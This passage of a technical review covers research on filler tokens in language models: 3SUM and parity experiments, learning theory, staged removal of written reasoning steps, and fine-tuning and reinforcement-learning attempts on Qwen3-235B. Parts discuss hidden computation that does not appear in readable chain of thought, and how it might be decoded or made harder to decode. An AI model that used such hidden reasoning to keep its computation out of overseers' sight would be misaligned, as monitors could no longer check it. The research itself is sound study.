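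In the first two layers, the top tokens at the dot positions were mainly numbers from the input and intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear among the top predictions in the third layer and dominated in the fourth. Even in the fourth layer, the second-ranked token was often the number that the written-out solution would have at that position. Bharadwaj concludes that the network does the calculation in its early layers and then overwrites the result with the dot it was trained to output. This timing fits the dot format, where a result must exist by the third layer for the answer position to use it.

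If the second-ranked token is the correct sum, the network must have computed that sum at or before the dot, because the sum appears nowhere in the text. But Bharadwaj doesn't say how often the token is correct, and even a correct token wouldn't prove that the answer depends on it. Half of the training sequences had a written step at that place, so the network may rank the step second there and work out the answer elsewhere. A direct test would be to change the hidden state at the dot that holds the match and see whether the answer changes from True to False.

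Bharadwaj also decoded whole solutions by choosing the highest-ranked token other than a dot whenever a dot ranked first. A companion post, also called *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reports that the final answers matched those from ordinary dot sequences in 100% of cases. This shows that the network can solve the problems in both formats, but not that it performs the same steps when it produces dots. The method feeds each chosen token back into the network, so the later positions no longer follow a row of dots. From then on the network is writing out a chain of thought, which it learned to do in half of its training.

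It's also uncertain whether this network needed its dots. Bharadwaj gives the list length as seven, and Pfau and colleagues' networks didn't need dots at length six. Bharadwaj also describes the written steps as instance-adaptive, the kind that failed to teach the use of dots on longer lists. But the decoded sequences in the appendix don't fit this description, because they mostly alternate a label and a digit, as the shortened pair sums do, and the labels run from 0 to 9, which would suit ten tuples. If the network trained on pair sums for ten three-digit tuples, it was working on lists where Pfau and colleagues found that dots help, and the decoded numbers would be much more relevant to how it uses the dots.

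A commenter on the post doubts that the ease of decoding generalizes to other hidden reasoning. Each dot replaces exactly one written token, so training pushes the network to hide its output but not to change its computation. The commenter suggests using one dot for every two written tokens, random filler tokens instead of a constant one, or a ratio that changes from example to example. With fewer dots than written tokens, the network couldn't give each step its own dot. To solve the task, it would have to reorganize the computation, and the second-ranked tokens might no longer spell out the steps.

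## The training that fails: dots alone, and written reasoning that adapts to the problem

Pfau and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether the result depends on it. Both removed the written-out pair sums that had made up half of the successful training data. One left only the dot sequences, and the other replaced the sums with a different kind of written reasoning, closer to how people solve problems. Neither reliably taught the networks to use the dots.

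### Training on dots alone

In filler-only training, every sequence consists of the tuples, a row of dots and the answer. Pfau and colleagues trained three networks this way on lists of 14 three-digit tuples, each starting from different random weights, and all three stayed at about 71% accuracy. A network of the same design trained on the half-and-half mixture reached 98% on lists of this size with only 60% of its dots, so suitable weights exist that filler-only training didn't find.

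The network has very little to learn from, because its only useful target is the True or False at the end of each sequence. That target doesn't show which pair the 40th dot should add, or even that adding pairs is a way to solve the problem.

Partial progress also barely lowers the loss. In the pair method, a correct sum at a dot doesn't help until the network can also find the matching tuple and read the result at the answer position. Even then, one working dot covers only 12 of the 364 possible triples, one for each tuple outside its pair, so if a list contains one matching triple, that dot finds it about 3% of the time. All dots share the same weights, so a matching step that works at one dot is available to the rest, but the network still has to learn which pair belongs to each position. With written-out sums, adding correctly lowers the loss right away, before the network can use the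 sums.

Pfau and colleagues describe 71% as the accuracy of an immediate answer, but the immediate-answer results they refer to stop at 12 tuples, where accuracy was 66%. Longer lists should be harder, so the higher score is odd. The share of lists whose correct answer is True might explain it. Three random three-digit tuples sum to zero once in 1,000 cases, so about 20% of random lists of 12 contain a matching triple, compared with about 30% of random lists of 14. If half of the lists had a planted triple and the rest were random, a network that always answered True would score 60% on lists of 12 and 65% on lists of 14. Pfau and colleagues don't report how they chose the lists, so this is only a guess. If it's right, the filler-only networks learned little more than which answer is more common.

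Three runs on one list size can't show that filler-only training always fails. A network might, for example, learn to use dots on short lists first and keep the skill as the lists get longer. Pfau and colleagues don't report trying this.

#### The same failure on other tasks

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports filler-only training on a different family of problems. The networks must combine a sequence of elements from a mathematical group into one result. In the simplest case, the elements are numbers and the network adds them modulo 60, so a random guess is right once in 60 times. The other three groups are harder because the order of the elements matters. On all four groups and at every sequence length, the filler-only networks' average accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of chance.

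The filler-only networks failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which networks can do without any dots. When He and colleagues gave networks without dots the correct running total as a target at every number, those networks solved the task. Networks that had to answer immediately, with only the final answer as a target, also failed. A single target at the end can therefore be too little for a network to learn a solution, even one that needs no dots, which suggests that the dots aren't what makes filler-only training hard.

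For sequences of up to 32 elements, He and colleagues trained for only 6,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 1.5 million examples. The successful 3SUM networks went through 10 million examples five times. More training might have helped on some tasks, but when He and colleagues extended answer-only training on a related yes-or-no problem to 120,000 steps, accuracy stayed at chance.

London and Kanade's models also never got above chance on parity when trained only on the final answer, with or without filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on filler followed by answers, and it didn't benefit from filler either.

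*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that reason with continuous hidden vectors instead of dots. When training used only the final answer as a target, the vectors drifted away from the structure of the model's token representations, and the paper concludes that such training doesn't produce meaningful steps. This is weaker evidence, because a vector can be useful to the computation without resembling any token.

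### Written reasoning that adapts to the problem

In the other ablation, the networks trained on a mixture of dot sequences and instance-adaptive chains of thought. These chains solve 3SUM one digit at a time. They find the triples whose first digits sum to zero, then check the second digits of only those triples. With three-digit tuples, they check the third digits only if the second digits also sum to zero.

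Pfau and colleagues give the example A15 B75 C22 D13. All sums are modulo 10.

| Triple | First digits | Second digits | What the chain contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 7 + 2 = 0 | 5 + 5 + 2 = 2 | A B C 15 75 22 2 |
| A, B, D | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 | not computed | nothing |
| A, C, D | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | not computed | nothing |
| B, C, D | 7 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 0 | B C D 75 22 13 0 |

The chain is therefore "A B C 15 75 22 2 B C D 75 22 13 0", followed by the answer True. Each entry lists a triple that passed the first check, its tuples from the question and the sum of their second digits. The sum is 2 for A, B and C, which fail the second check, and 0 for B, C and D, which pass it.

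The chain includes second-digit sums only for triples that passed the first check, so the position of each entry depends on earlier results. If A were 35 instead of 15, no triple containing A would pass the first check, and the entry for B, C and D would move from the eighth token to the first. In the pair-sum format, by contrast, C + D is always the sixth entry for a list of four tuples.

With dots, the network can't follow this procedure in the same order. The eighth dot should begin the entry for the second triple that passed, but the network can't determine which triple that is until it has checked the first digits. The written chain contains that result as text, in the tokens "B C D", but with dots each dependent step uses up more of the network's four layers.

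The network can still solve the same problem with dots if it computes every case in advance. It could add both digits of all four triples at once, including the two triples that the written chain skips. The pair method is another parallel solution. But the adaptive chains don't show either method, so the network would have to discover one from the final answers.

#### Eight failures and one exception

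Pfau and colleagues trained nine networks this way, on lists of 10, 12 or 14 three-digit tuples. Eight of them, including every network trained on lists of 12 or 14, showed no transfer from the written chains to the dots. Their accuracy on dot sequences was no higher than that of an immediate answer.

The exception was a network trained on lists of 10, which got more than 95% of the dot sequences right. It still got 93.0% right with only a tenth of its dots, so Pfau and colleagues conclude that it made minimal use of them.

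That is probably true of most of the dots, but the remaining tenth may still have mattered. If this network had about two dots per pair, as in the other experiments, a tenth would be nine dots for 45 pairs. Each dot would have to handle five pairs, and a hidden state of 384 numbers has room for five sums. Pfau and colleagues don't report a test without dots, which would show whether the network needed them. Dots begin to help at roughly ten three-digit tuples, so an unusually successful network might manage lists of this length without them.

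If the ambiguous baseline for lists of eight did train on this mixture, the adaptive chains may explain why it outperformed networks trained only on immediate answers. Perhaps training on them taught the network to compute more at the tuple positions.

### Whether dependence between steps is the cause

Pfau and colleagues attribute the failure to the sequential structure of the adaptive chains, but these chains differ from the pair sums in several other ways.

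| | Pair sums | Adaptive chains |
|---|---|---|
| Length for 14 tuples | about 180 tokens for every list | roughly 250 tokens on average, but it varies with the list |
| Sequences left out | none reported | the longest 5% |
| What a given place contains | always the same pair | whichever triple comes next |
| Results shown | the sum of each pair, or the tuple that completes it | triples that pass the first check, their copied digits and the sums of later digits |
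| Training epochs | 5 | 10 |
| Later steps depend on earlier ones | no | yes |

The average length for adaptive chains is an estimate, which assumes that about a tenth of the 364 triples pass the first check by chance and that each of those adds about seven tokens. Pfau and colleagues left out the longest sequences to save computation.

The difference in epochs can't easily explain the failure, because the networks with adaptive chains trained for longer. The difference in which results the chains show is harder to rule out. An adaptive chain never contains the sum of a pair, so the written half no longer teaches the calculation that dots would need for the pair method. The networks might have failed even if the steps had been independent of each other.

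The adaptive chains may also make the problem too easy. They reduce it to sums of single digits, and Pfau and colleagues found that a network can solve lists of ten single digits without dots. A network can therefore learn to write the chains without learning to spread the work over many positions.

It's also unclear whether the networks learned the written procedure, because Pfau and colleagues report accuracy on dot sequences but not on the adaptive chains. If the networks couldn't complete the chains, they would have had little to transfer to the dot sequences.

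#### Controls that would isolate it

A better experiment would change only the dependence between steps. The shortened pair-sum format already shows one random digit of each sum. An adaptive version for two-digit tuples could instead show the first digit of the next sum if the last digit written was even, and the second if it was odd. Both versions would have the same length, the same pairs in the same places and one digit from each sum. If networks learned to use dots from the random version but not from the adaptive one, the dependence between steps would be the likely cause.

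Another control would keep the kind of results in the adaptive chains but remove the dependence. The written half would list every triple in a fixed order with the sums of all its digits, whether or not the first digits sum to zero. Ten tuples form 120 triples, so the sequences would be long but manageable. If the model still didn't use the dots, dependence couldn't be the whole explanation.

No one appears to have published either control, or a rerun of the original ablation with more networks. He et al. trained networks on strictly sequential chains, in which each written step is the running result so far. With these chains, the networks solved the task at every sequence length. When filler replaced the chains at test time, accuracy fell to chance on all four groups, including addition modulo 60, which doesn't require sequential steps. But these networks had never seen filler in training,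 so they couldn't have learned to use it, whereas half of the training sequences in the adaptive ablation contained dots.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a more direct way to teach extra positions from ordinary written solutions. It uses the tokens of a solution as targets at the padding positions and trains all these positions in parallel. This gives them dense supervision, which the dots in the 3SUM experiments lacked. However, the model is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. The loops provide some of the depth that sequential steps need, so the method doesn't test whether an ordinary transformer could learn from the same targets.

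Later papers often state the requirement without these qualifications. *Reading Between the Dots* says the result shows that small transformers can learn to use filler only with parallelizable chains of thought for the specific task. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls specific dense supervision a requirement. The direct evidence from 3SUM for this requirement is twelve training runs of a 34-million-parameter network, three with dots alone and nine with adaptive chains.

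### From 3SUM to ordinary text

Pfau and colleagues chose adaptive chains because they resemble the reasoning that people write down. Someone solving an equation, for example, tries an approach, looks at the result and decides what to do next. If most written reasoning works like this, language models rarely see a problem split into independent parts. To use filler on such problems, a model would have to discover a parallel method from examples of only sequential ones. The small networks mostly failed to do this on 3SUM, which suggests that ordinary text is poor training for using filler.

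London and Kanade agree that training data for reasoning are mostly sequential. They think a language model is more likely to learn to write tokens that are meaningful for the problem, and that the risk of deceptive reasoning through filler is limited. According to *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a general method for spreading computation over filler is possible in theory, but it would be surprising if a model found one by accident during reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs).

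But Pfau and colleagues didn't rule out that large models would learn to use filler. They expected this to happen if two conditions were met:

- Natural language contains enough problems that a transformer can solve in parallel across many tokens.
- Natural-language text provides adequate supervision for solving them in parallel, and not only adaptive chains of thought.

It's easy to find problems that fit the first condition. For example, a model answering a question about a long document can check each passage separately. 2SUM-Transform imitates the format of such questions.

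The second condition is harder to judge. Some text shows independent results side by side, such as a multiplication table, where each entry depends only on its row and column. But half of the successful 3SUM mixture consisted of problems of the same kind with dots in place of the written results. Those problems trained the network to do the work without writing it out, which a table alone doesn't do.

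Ordinary text rarely has a row of dots between a question and its answer, but other easily predicted tokens can serve the same purpose, such as Pfau and colleagues' examples of a "Lorem ipsum" passage and a repetition of the user's question. Most text contains predictable stretches followed by something harder to predict. Earlier research they cite found that hidden states at one token can help a model predict tokens several places later, so language models already do some of the computation for later tokens in advance.

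Large language models also have an advantage over the 3SUM networks, which began with random weights and had to learn both the arithmetic and how to divide it among the dots. A language model can learn arithmetic from other text, and might then need much less supervision to learn to spread it over filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would fail as the language models of the time did.

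In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the later models did better on math problems when given filler, without special training to use it. Greenblatt hadn't selected the problems for being easy to solve in parallel. Either ordinary training data contain more suitable supervision than the 3SUM results suggested, or large models need less of it to learn to use filler.

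## Why intermediate targets matter: what is proved for parity

The evidence from 3SUM that training needs intermediate targets comes from a few runs of one small network. For a simpler task called k-parity, there are proofs that, under certain conditions, training on answers alone fails, training with intermediate targets succeeds, and a network can then learn to carry out the intermediate steps at blank positions.

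### The k-parity task

The input is a list of n random bits, each −1 or +1. The answer is the product of the bits at k secret positions, which are the same in every example. Each training example contains the bits and the answer, but not the positions, so the network has to learn which positions matter. The product is −1 when an odd number of the secret bits are −1, so this is the parity problem in different notation.

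Suppose there are eight bits, and the secret positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 hold −1, +1, −1 and −1. The first pair gives (−1) · (+1) = −1 and the second gives (−1) · (−1) = +1. The answer is the product of these two results, (−1) · (+1) = −1.

When k is a power of two, this pairing forms a tree. For 16 secret bits, the tree has 15 products: eight of two bits, four of four bits, two of eight bits, and the answer, which is the product of all 16. The 14 products below the answer are the intermediate steps.

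### Why the answer alone gives almost no signal

A network that has found three of the four secret positions is right exactly half the time, the same as one that has found none, because its product is off by a factor of the fourth bit, which is −1 half the time. Finding only some of the positions therefore doesn't reduce the loss that gradient descent minimizes.

The gradient itself shows how weak the signal is. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x and y the correct answer, and suppose training minimizes the average of ½(y − f(x))². If g(x) is the rate at which f(x) changes as one weight moves, the gradient for that weight is

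average of f(x) · g(x) − average of y · g(x).

Only the second term depends on the secret positions. It measures how well g correlates with the answer. Parities with different secret sets are uncorrelated, because when we multiply two of them, the bits they share cancel ((−1)² = 1) and the product of the remaining bits averages to zero. A single function g therefore can't correlate strongly with many of them. If there are M possible secret sets, the squares of g's correlations with the M parities add up to at most the average of g², so on average each square is at most 1/M of that.

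With 30 bits, of which 16 are secret, M is about 145 million, and the typical correlation is at most about 1/12,000 of the size of g. Chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√B in a gradient averaged over B examples, so the signal would stand out only with more than about 145 million examples. With 64 bits, of which 32 are secret, it would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

#### The lower bound and its conditions

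*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) used an earlier theorem of this kind to prove an exponential gap in the number of updates needed for k = n/2. A simple recurrent network (which reads its input one token at a time) learns the task in a polynomial number of updates if it is trained with a target for every product in the tree. Neural networks trained on answers alone do little better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential in n.

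Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the negative result to training sets of limited size. Their lower bound has these conditions:

- The number of secret bits k grows in proportion to n, and the secret set is random.
- The network can be any differentiable model whose gradients grow at most polynomially with n.
- Training uses only gradients averaged over the whole training set. These contain a small error, which an adversary may choose.
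- The number of gradient computations is at most polynomial in n.

The average squared error then stays within a vanishing amount of 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0.

The result is strongest for a training set of exponential size. In smaller sets, different parities correlate by chance, which weakens the argument. For gradients like those of Kim and Suzuki's own transformer, the bound applies to n^(11+ε) examples, for any ε > 0, and shows only that training needs more than about n^(ε/4) gradient computations. For 64 bits, 64¹¹ is about 7 × 10¹⁹ examples, so this version doesn't cover training sets of realistic size.

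The answers still contain enough information to find the secret positions. Each example is in effect a linear equation about which positions are secret, and the standard method of Gaussian elimination solves the whole system from about n examples. The bound doesn't cover Gaussian elimination because it applies only to methods that use averages, and Gaussian elimination has to combine individual examples. For the same reason, the bound doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each update from a few examples. Wies and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if it starts from a complex, specially designed set of weights, but ordinary training starts from random ones.

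Experiments fill part of this gap. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, to compute the parity of 16 out of 32 bits. It learned the task easily with intermediate targets but learned nothing from answers alone in more than 2 million steps. Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, with up to 32 secret bits. When only the final answer had a target, the network's outputs settled near 0. This network had an extra position for every product in the tree and could run repeatedly on its own results, so it could do more computation than filler tokens allow. Using several layers instead of repeated runs didn't help either.

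### How the products of pairs restore the signal

With a target for the first pair product, the network no longer has to find all the secret positions at once. Thirty bits form only 435 pairs, and training can search them for the right one with a single gradient.

In Kim and Suzuki's network, attention takes a weighted average t of the earlier positions, and a fixed function φ turns t into the output. The function is −1 at t = 0 and +1 at t = −1 and t = 1. If attention rests equally on two bits a and b, each ±1, then φ((a + b)/2) = a · b, because the average is 0 when the bits differ and ±1 when they agree. Since φ is fixed, the network can multiply two bits without training and only has to learn which positions to attend to.

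At the start, attention is spread evenly, so t is the average of all the bits, which is close to 0. Near 0, φ(t) is approximately −1 + c · t² for some constant c. Squaring the average produces the product of every pair of bits, each with a weight of about 1/n². The product of 16 secret bits correlates with none of these pairwise products, but a target such as bit 2 times bit 3 correlates with exactly one, so the gradient increases the attention to positions 2 and 3.

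The gradient for one position adds up that position's products with all n others. The right partner contributes a correlation of 1. With B examples, each wrong partner contributes about 1/√B by chance, and all of them together contribute at most about n/√B. The right partner's contribution is therefore larger than this total once B is somewhat larger than n². Kim and Suzuki prove that n^(2+ε) examples are enough for the network to learn every step in one large update.

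That result uses teacher forcing, which means that during training the network is given the correct earlier products when it predicts the next one. When the network had to use its own earlier products, it got better at the intermediate steps, but its final answers never improved. It can't predict a product of four bits from two pair products that are still wrong. Kim and Suzuki could drop teacher forcing only by adding a filter that blocked the later steps until the earlier ones worked.

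### Removing the written steps in stages

So far, the network still has to write out its steps to answer a new question. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced an internalization curriculum called Stepwise Internalization. Training starts with all the steps written out and gradually removes them until only the answer remains.

For 12 × 34, the written steps are the partial products 48 and 360, with their digits reversed. The network first learns to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then the answer. Next it trains on "4 + 0 6 3", then on "+ 0 6 3", and so on until it writes the answer directly after the question. Each stage requires it to compute only a little more internally than it already could.

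The table compares this method's accuracy with that of models trained on written steps or on answers alone. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Model and task | Written steps | Answers alone | After staged removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 68% | 38% | 51% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 74% | 28% | 31% |

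The gains on word problems are much smaller than those on multiplication, and Phi-3 gained almost nothing. Training was also delicate. Each time tokens were removed, the loss changed abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) every time and sometimes removed a few extra tokens at random to soften the next change. On 7 × 7 multiplication, removing 16 tokens per pass through the data worked worse than removing eight.

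This method deletes the written steps and leaves no filler in their place. It shows that a model can keep a skill after the steps are gone, but it has to fit the computation into the positions of the question and the answer.

### Parity at blank positions

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the position of each removed product but replaced its content with a zero. The network therefore ends up with a row of identical padding tokens, which are effectively filler tokens. They also removed a whole level of the tree at a time, which reduces the number of stages from k − 1 to log₂ k.

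In stage 1 of the eight-bit example above, the sequence after the bits is −1, +1, −1, which are the two pair products and the answer. The first layer learns that the first product combines positions 2 and 3 and the second combines positions 5 and 8. The network has no access to the value it is predicting. In stage 2, the sequence is 0, 0, −1. The first layer still computes −1 and +1, but these now exist only as hidden states at the blank positions. The second layer learns to attend to both and multiply them.

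For the second layer, those hidden states look almost the same as the written products did, so it faces the same easy search for a pair that the first layer faced. No layer ever has to learn a product of more than two values. With 16 secret bits, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Products written out | Blank positions | What the new layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 8 products of two bits |
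| 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 products of four bits |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 2 products of eight bits |
| 4 | 1, the answer | 14 | the product of all 16 |

By the last stage, the training data look like filler-only training, but every blank position had its own target earlier in training. The supervision is therefore dense across the curriculum as a whole, though not in the final stage.

#### The theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that this works for a transformer with log₂ k layers and log₂ k training stages, when k grows in proportion to n. Each stage takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of about n^(2+ε) examples. For large enough n, the trained network is almost certain to compute the answer with exponentially small error, in a single forward pass with all intermediate positions blank.

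Training a new layer could disturb the old ones, which is a difficulty for the proof. Huang and colleagues therefore round the attention weights to the nearest whole number after each update. The gradients for a layer that already works are so small that rounding returns its weights to their previous values.

In their experiment, a four-layer network learned parities of 16 secret bits out of 30 and reached 100% accuracy with its steps blanked. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared, then quickly fell. In the trained network, attention at each blank position settled on the two values it had to multiply, so the network seems to run the written algorithm at its blanks. This is more direct evidence than the 3SUM experiments provide.

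The experiment uses 30 bits, which may be too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply. With ε = 1, for example, the theorem's step size would leave only about 17% of the attention on each of the two correct bits.

#### Steps that depend on each other

Pfau and colleagues concluded that filler can replace only written steps that don't depend on one another. In the parity tree, the steps above the first level depend on earlier ones, yet filler still replaced them. This is possible because each level has its own layer, so its results are ready for the next layer, and because each position always computes the same part of the tree, unlike in the adaptive chains for 3SUM. The parity result suggests that filler can replace some dependent steps if the layout is fixed and the network has enough layers.

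Networks still need enough layers, however good the supervision. The networks that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought had a target for every running product. When the order of the elements mattered, they could still follow only about eight elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight, regardless of input length.

### How much the architecture gives away

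Huang and colleagues' network differs from a standard transformer in ways that make parity much easier to learn.

| | Standard transformer | Huang and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at a step's position | can reach all earlier positions | can reach only lower levels of the tree |
| Where a layer computes something new | at every position | only at its own level of the tree |
| Feedforward network | has to learn its function | multiplies two values from the start |
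| Attention scores | depend on content and position | depend on position alone |

The first two rows describe the attention mask and the gates. The mask sets which positions can attend to which, and the gates make each layer compute at one level of the tree and pass on the existing values at the others. Huang and colleagues set both by hand from the tree's levels. The network therefore only has to learn which two positions belong to each product. It doesn't have to learn the number of steps, which layer should do each one, or how to combine two values.

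The mask and gates don't reveal the secret bits, because the same ones work for every secret set of a given size. Answer-only training would still have to find the right set among 145 million in the 30-bit task. The lower bound applies to any differentiable network with moderate gradients, including this one, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the success.

But the proof relies on the gates. Without them, an untrained layer averages many random bits to nearly 0, and φ turns this into nearly −1, so the next layer receives nearly the same value from almost every position. Huang and colleagues calculate that this adds noise of order 1/n to a signal of order 1/n². A standard transformer might avoid the problem in some other way, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

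Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result with different simplifications. Their network has a single layer, and the written steps are running parities: the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on. The curriculum deletes these steps one at a time. By the time the network has to compute the parity of five secret bits directly, it already attends to the first four and only has to find the fifth. Attention counts the ones among the secret bits, and a fixed zigzag function gives 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one.

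This network needs neither blank positions nor one layer per level, but its built-in zigzag function already does the hardest part of computing parity. Both proofs show that staged removal can lead gradient descent to a solution it wouldn't find from training on answers alone, but they don't show that the network needs filler to represent that solution.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers that had to learn their own feedforward functions. The task was to keep a running total modulo some number for up to 25 steps. Training on answers alone failed. Staged removal often succeeded, sometimes even with one layer, but it was much less reliable when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the training inputs. Networks that wrote out their steps did as well or nearly as well on such inputs. An internalized solution can be a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs.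 The parity theorems don't capture this risk because they fix the feedforward function in advance.

#### Stages or a mixture

The order of the stages may not be essential. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on a single mixture of examples, with chains of every length from none to complete and a hint about how long the answer should be. The networks learned both to answer directly and to write out the full chain. The mixture resembles the one that worked for 3SUM.

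They found the same with ordinary feedforward networks on parities of 12 secret bits out of 25, with 10% of the answers deliberately wrong, which defeats Gaussian elimination. Direct training failed, while a curriculum and a mixture both worked. In this experiment, the intermediate parities were extra inputs that training gradually blanked, and the only target was the final answer. Training can therefore provide information about the intermediate steps as inputs instead of targets.

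### Scratch space without targets

A network might also learn to use extra positions without any information about what to compute there. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* studies this for scratchpads, where a model writes intermediate tokens. With an agnostic scratchpad, the model gets the space but no training targets for it. With an educated scratchpad, the targets are the correct intermediate steps.

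*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) relates a task's difficulty to its globality, roughly the number of input tokens that must be considered together to learn anything about the answer. For k-parity, this number is k, since any smaller set of bits gives no information about the answer. Agnostic scratchpads don't remove this difficulty. Educated ones can, but models trained with them may do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the general claim that tasks of high globality require a chain of thought for efficient learning is still a conjecture.

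London and Kanade's two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and no written steps, but they failed when the pause tokens had no targets of their own. The target for the j-th pause token was 1 if the input contained at least j ones, and 0 otherwise. For four bits with three ones, the targets are 1, 1, 1, 0, and the parity is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, or odd. Each target depends only on the input, so one layer can compute them all and the next can combine them. This is dense supervision for parallel steps, applied directly to the filler tokens.

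The benefit of the pause tokens is also hard to isolate. In an ordinary transformer only the last position can see the whole input, so the network without pause tokens had running parities as targets instead of thresholds. Its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When London and Kanade let the other positions see the whole input too, a network with the threshold targets but no pause tokens stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. The network with pause tokens did better still, but much of its advantage over the ordinary network may come from letting more positions see the whole input.

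London and Kanade's task also has no secret positions, because the parity includes every bit. Since only one parity is possible, the argument about millions of candidate sets doesn't apply. Answer-only training must fail for another reason, such as the isolated solutions that Hahn and Rofin describe. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* derives a favorable learning guarantee for this version of parity with a chain of thought, and a much less favorable one without it.

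Parity is an extreme case because partial solutions don't help. On tasks where they do, training on answers alone can be enough. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to chain two, three or four facts together without writing out the steps. The models succeeded, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

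## Attempts to train large language models to use filler

A large language model can already do arithmetic, so it might learn to use filler with less supervision than the 3SUM networks needed. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model from Alibaba that benefits from filler in only a few settings. They used fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, the two standard methods of post-training (the training that follows pretraining on general text). Neither method produced a lasting gain from filler.

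### Imitating a model that gains from filler

The fine-tuning examples came from Claude Opus 4.5, which does better on arithmetic with filler. Each one consisted of an arithmetic problem, filler that Opus 4.5 had written, and the answer. Baherwani and colleagues varied three things:

- The filler was either a count from 1 to 100 or a row of ellipses.
- The loss covered either the whole output or only the answer.
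- The training set contained either all the problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler.

In every combination, Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and got better at the problems, but it improved just as much without filler. Baherwani and colleagues don't give the accuracies. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Varying LoRA's settings made no difference.

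The examples contain nothing about what Opus 4.5 computed. It may work out parts of the answer while it counts to 100, but those results stay in its hidden states, and the text is the same count for every problem. When the loss covers the filler, Qwen practises counting, which it could already do. When the loss covers only the answer, the method is a form of filler-only training. If Opus 4.5 got the answer right, a calculator would have given the same one. Opus 4.5 otherwise contributes only the choice of problems. Those it solved with filler may be easier to solve in parallel, but the examples don't show how.

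An informal experiment on ordinary text, *attempting base model inference scaling with filler tokens*, had a similar result. Its author fine-tuned four base models (models with no post-training) on text in which a copy followed each token, as in "The The quick quick brown brown". The loss covered only the original tokens. After fine-tuning, only a DeepSeek model predicted new text better than it had without the copies, and the improvement was marginal. This experiment also used LoRA, and the author suspects that training all the weights or training for longer might have worked better.

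### Rewarding correct answers

Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train all of Qwen's weights. Each prompt contained ten solved examples with filler, followed by a new problem. The model wrote its own filler and then its answer. The main task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The reward was 1 if the answer was exactly right and 0 otherwise.

In each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 32 problems. Each attempt then received an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

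advantage = (reward − average reward) / average reward,

where the average covers the 32 attempts at the same problem. If eight of them are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer has an advantage of +3 and a wrong one −1. If 24 are right, a right answer has only +0.33. Rare successes therefore count for more. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, and another problem takes that one's place.

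Training makes answer tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The filler tokens always have an advantage of zero, so a right answer doesn't directly make the filler before it more likely. But as in filler-only training, the gradient for the answer reaches the hidden states at the filler positions through attention. If a slightly different computation at the 40th filler token would make the right answer more likely, the gradient moves the weights towards that computation.

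Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model to compute at filler positions, but it gives very little information about what to compute. Fine-tuning at least supplies all seven or eight digits of the product, while the reward shows only whether the whole number is right. The model received about 117,000 of these rewards in 114 steps.

#### Better answers, but no filler gain

Over those 114 steps, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. Some of this improvement may come from learning the format, because even before this training the model got about 70% right when the prompt contained ten examples.

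Baherwani and colleagues then tested for a filler gain on 10,000 problems:

| Condition after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 73.19% |
| Random numbers supplied as filler | 73.62% |
| Random numbers written by the model | 73.30% |

The largest difference, 0.43 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. With this many problems, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 1.7. The instructions allowed the model to encode its reasoning in the choice and order of the filler tokens, but the numbers it wrote itself didn't help either.

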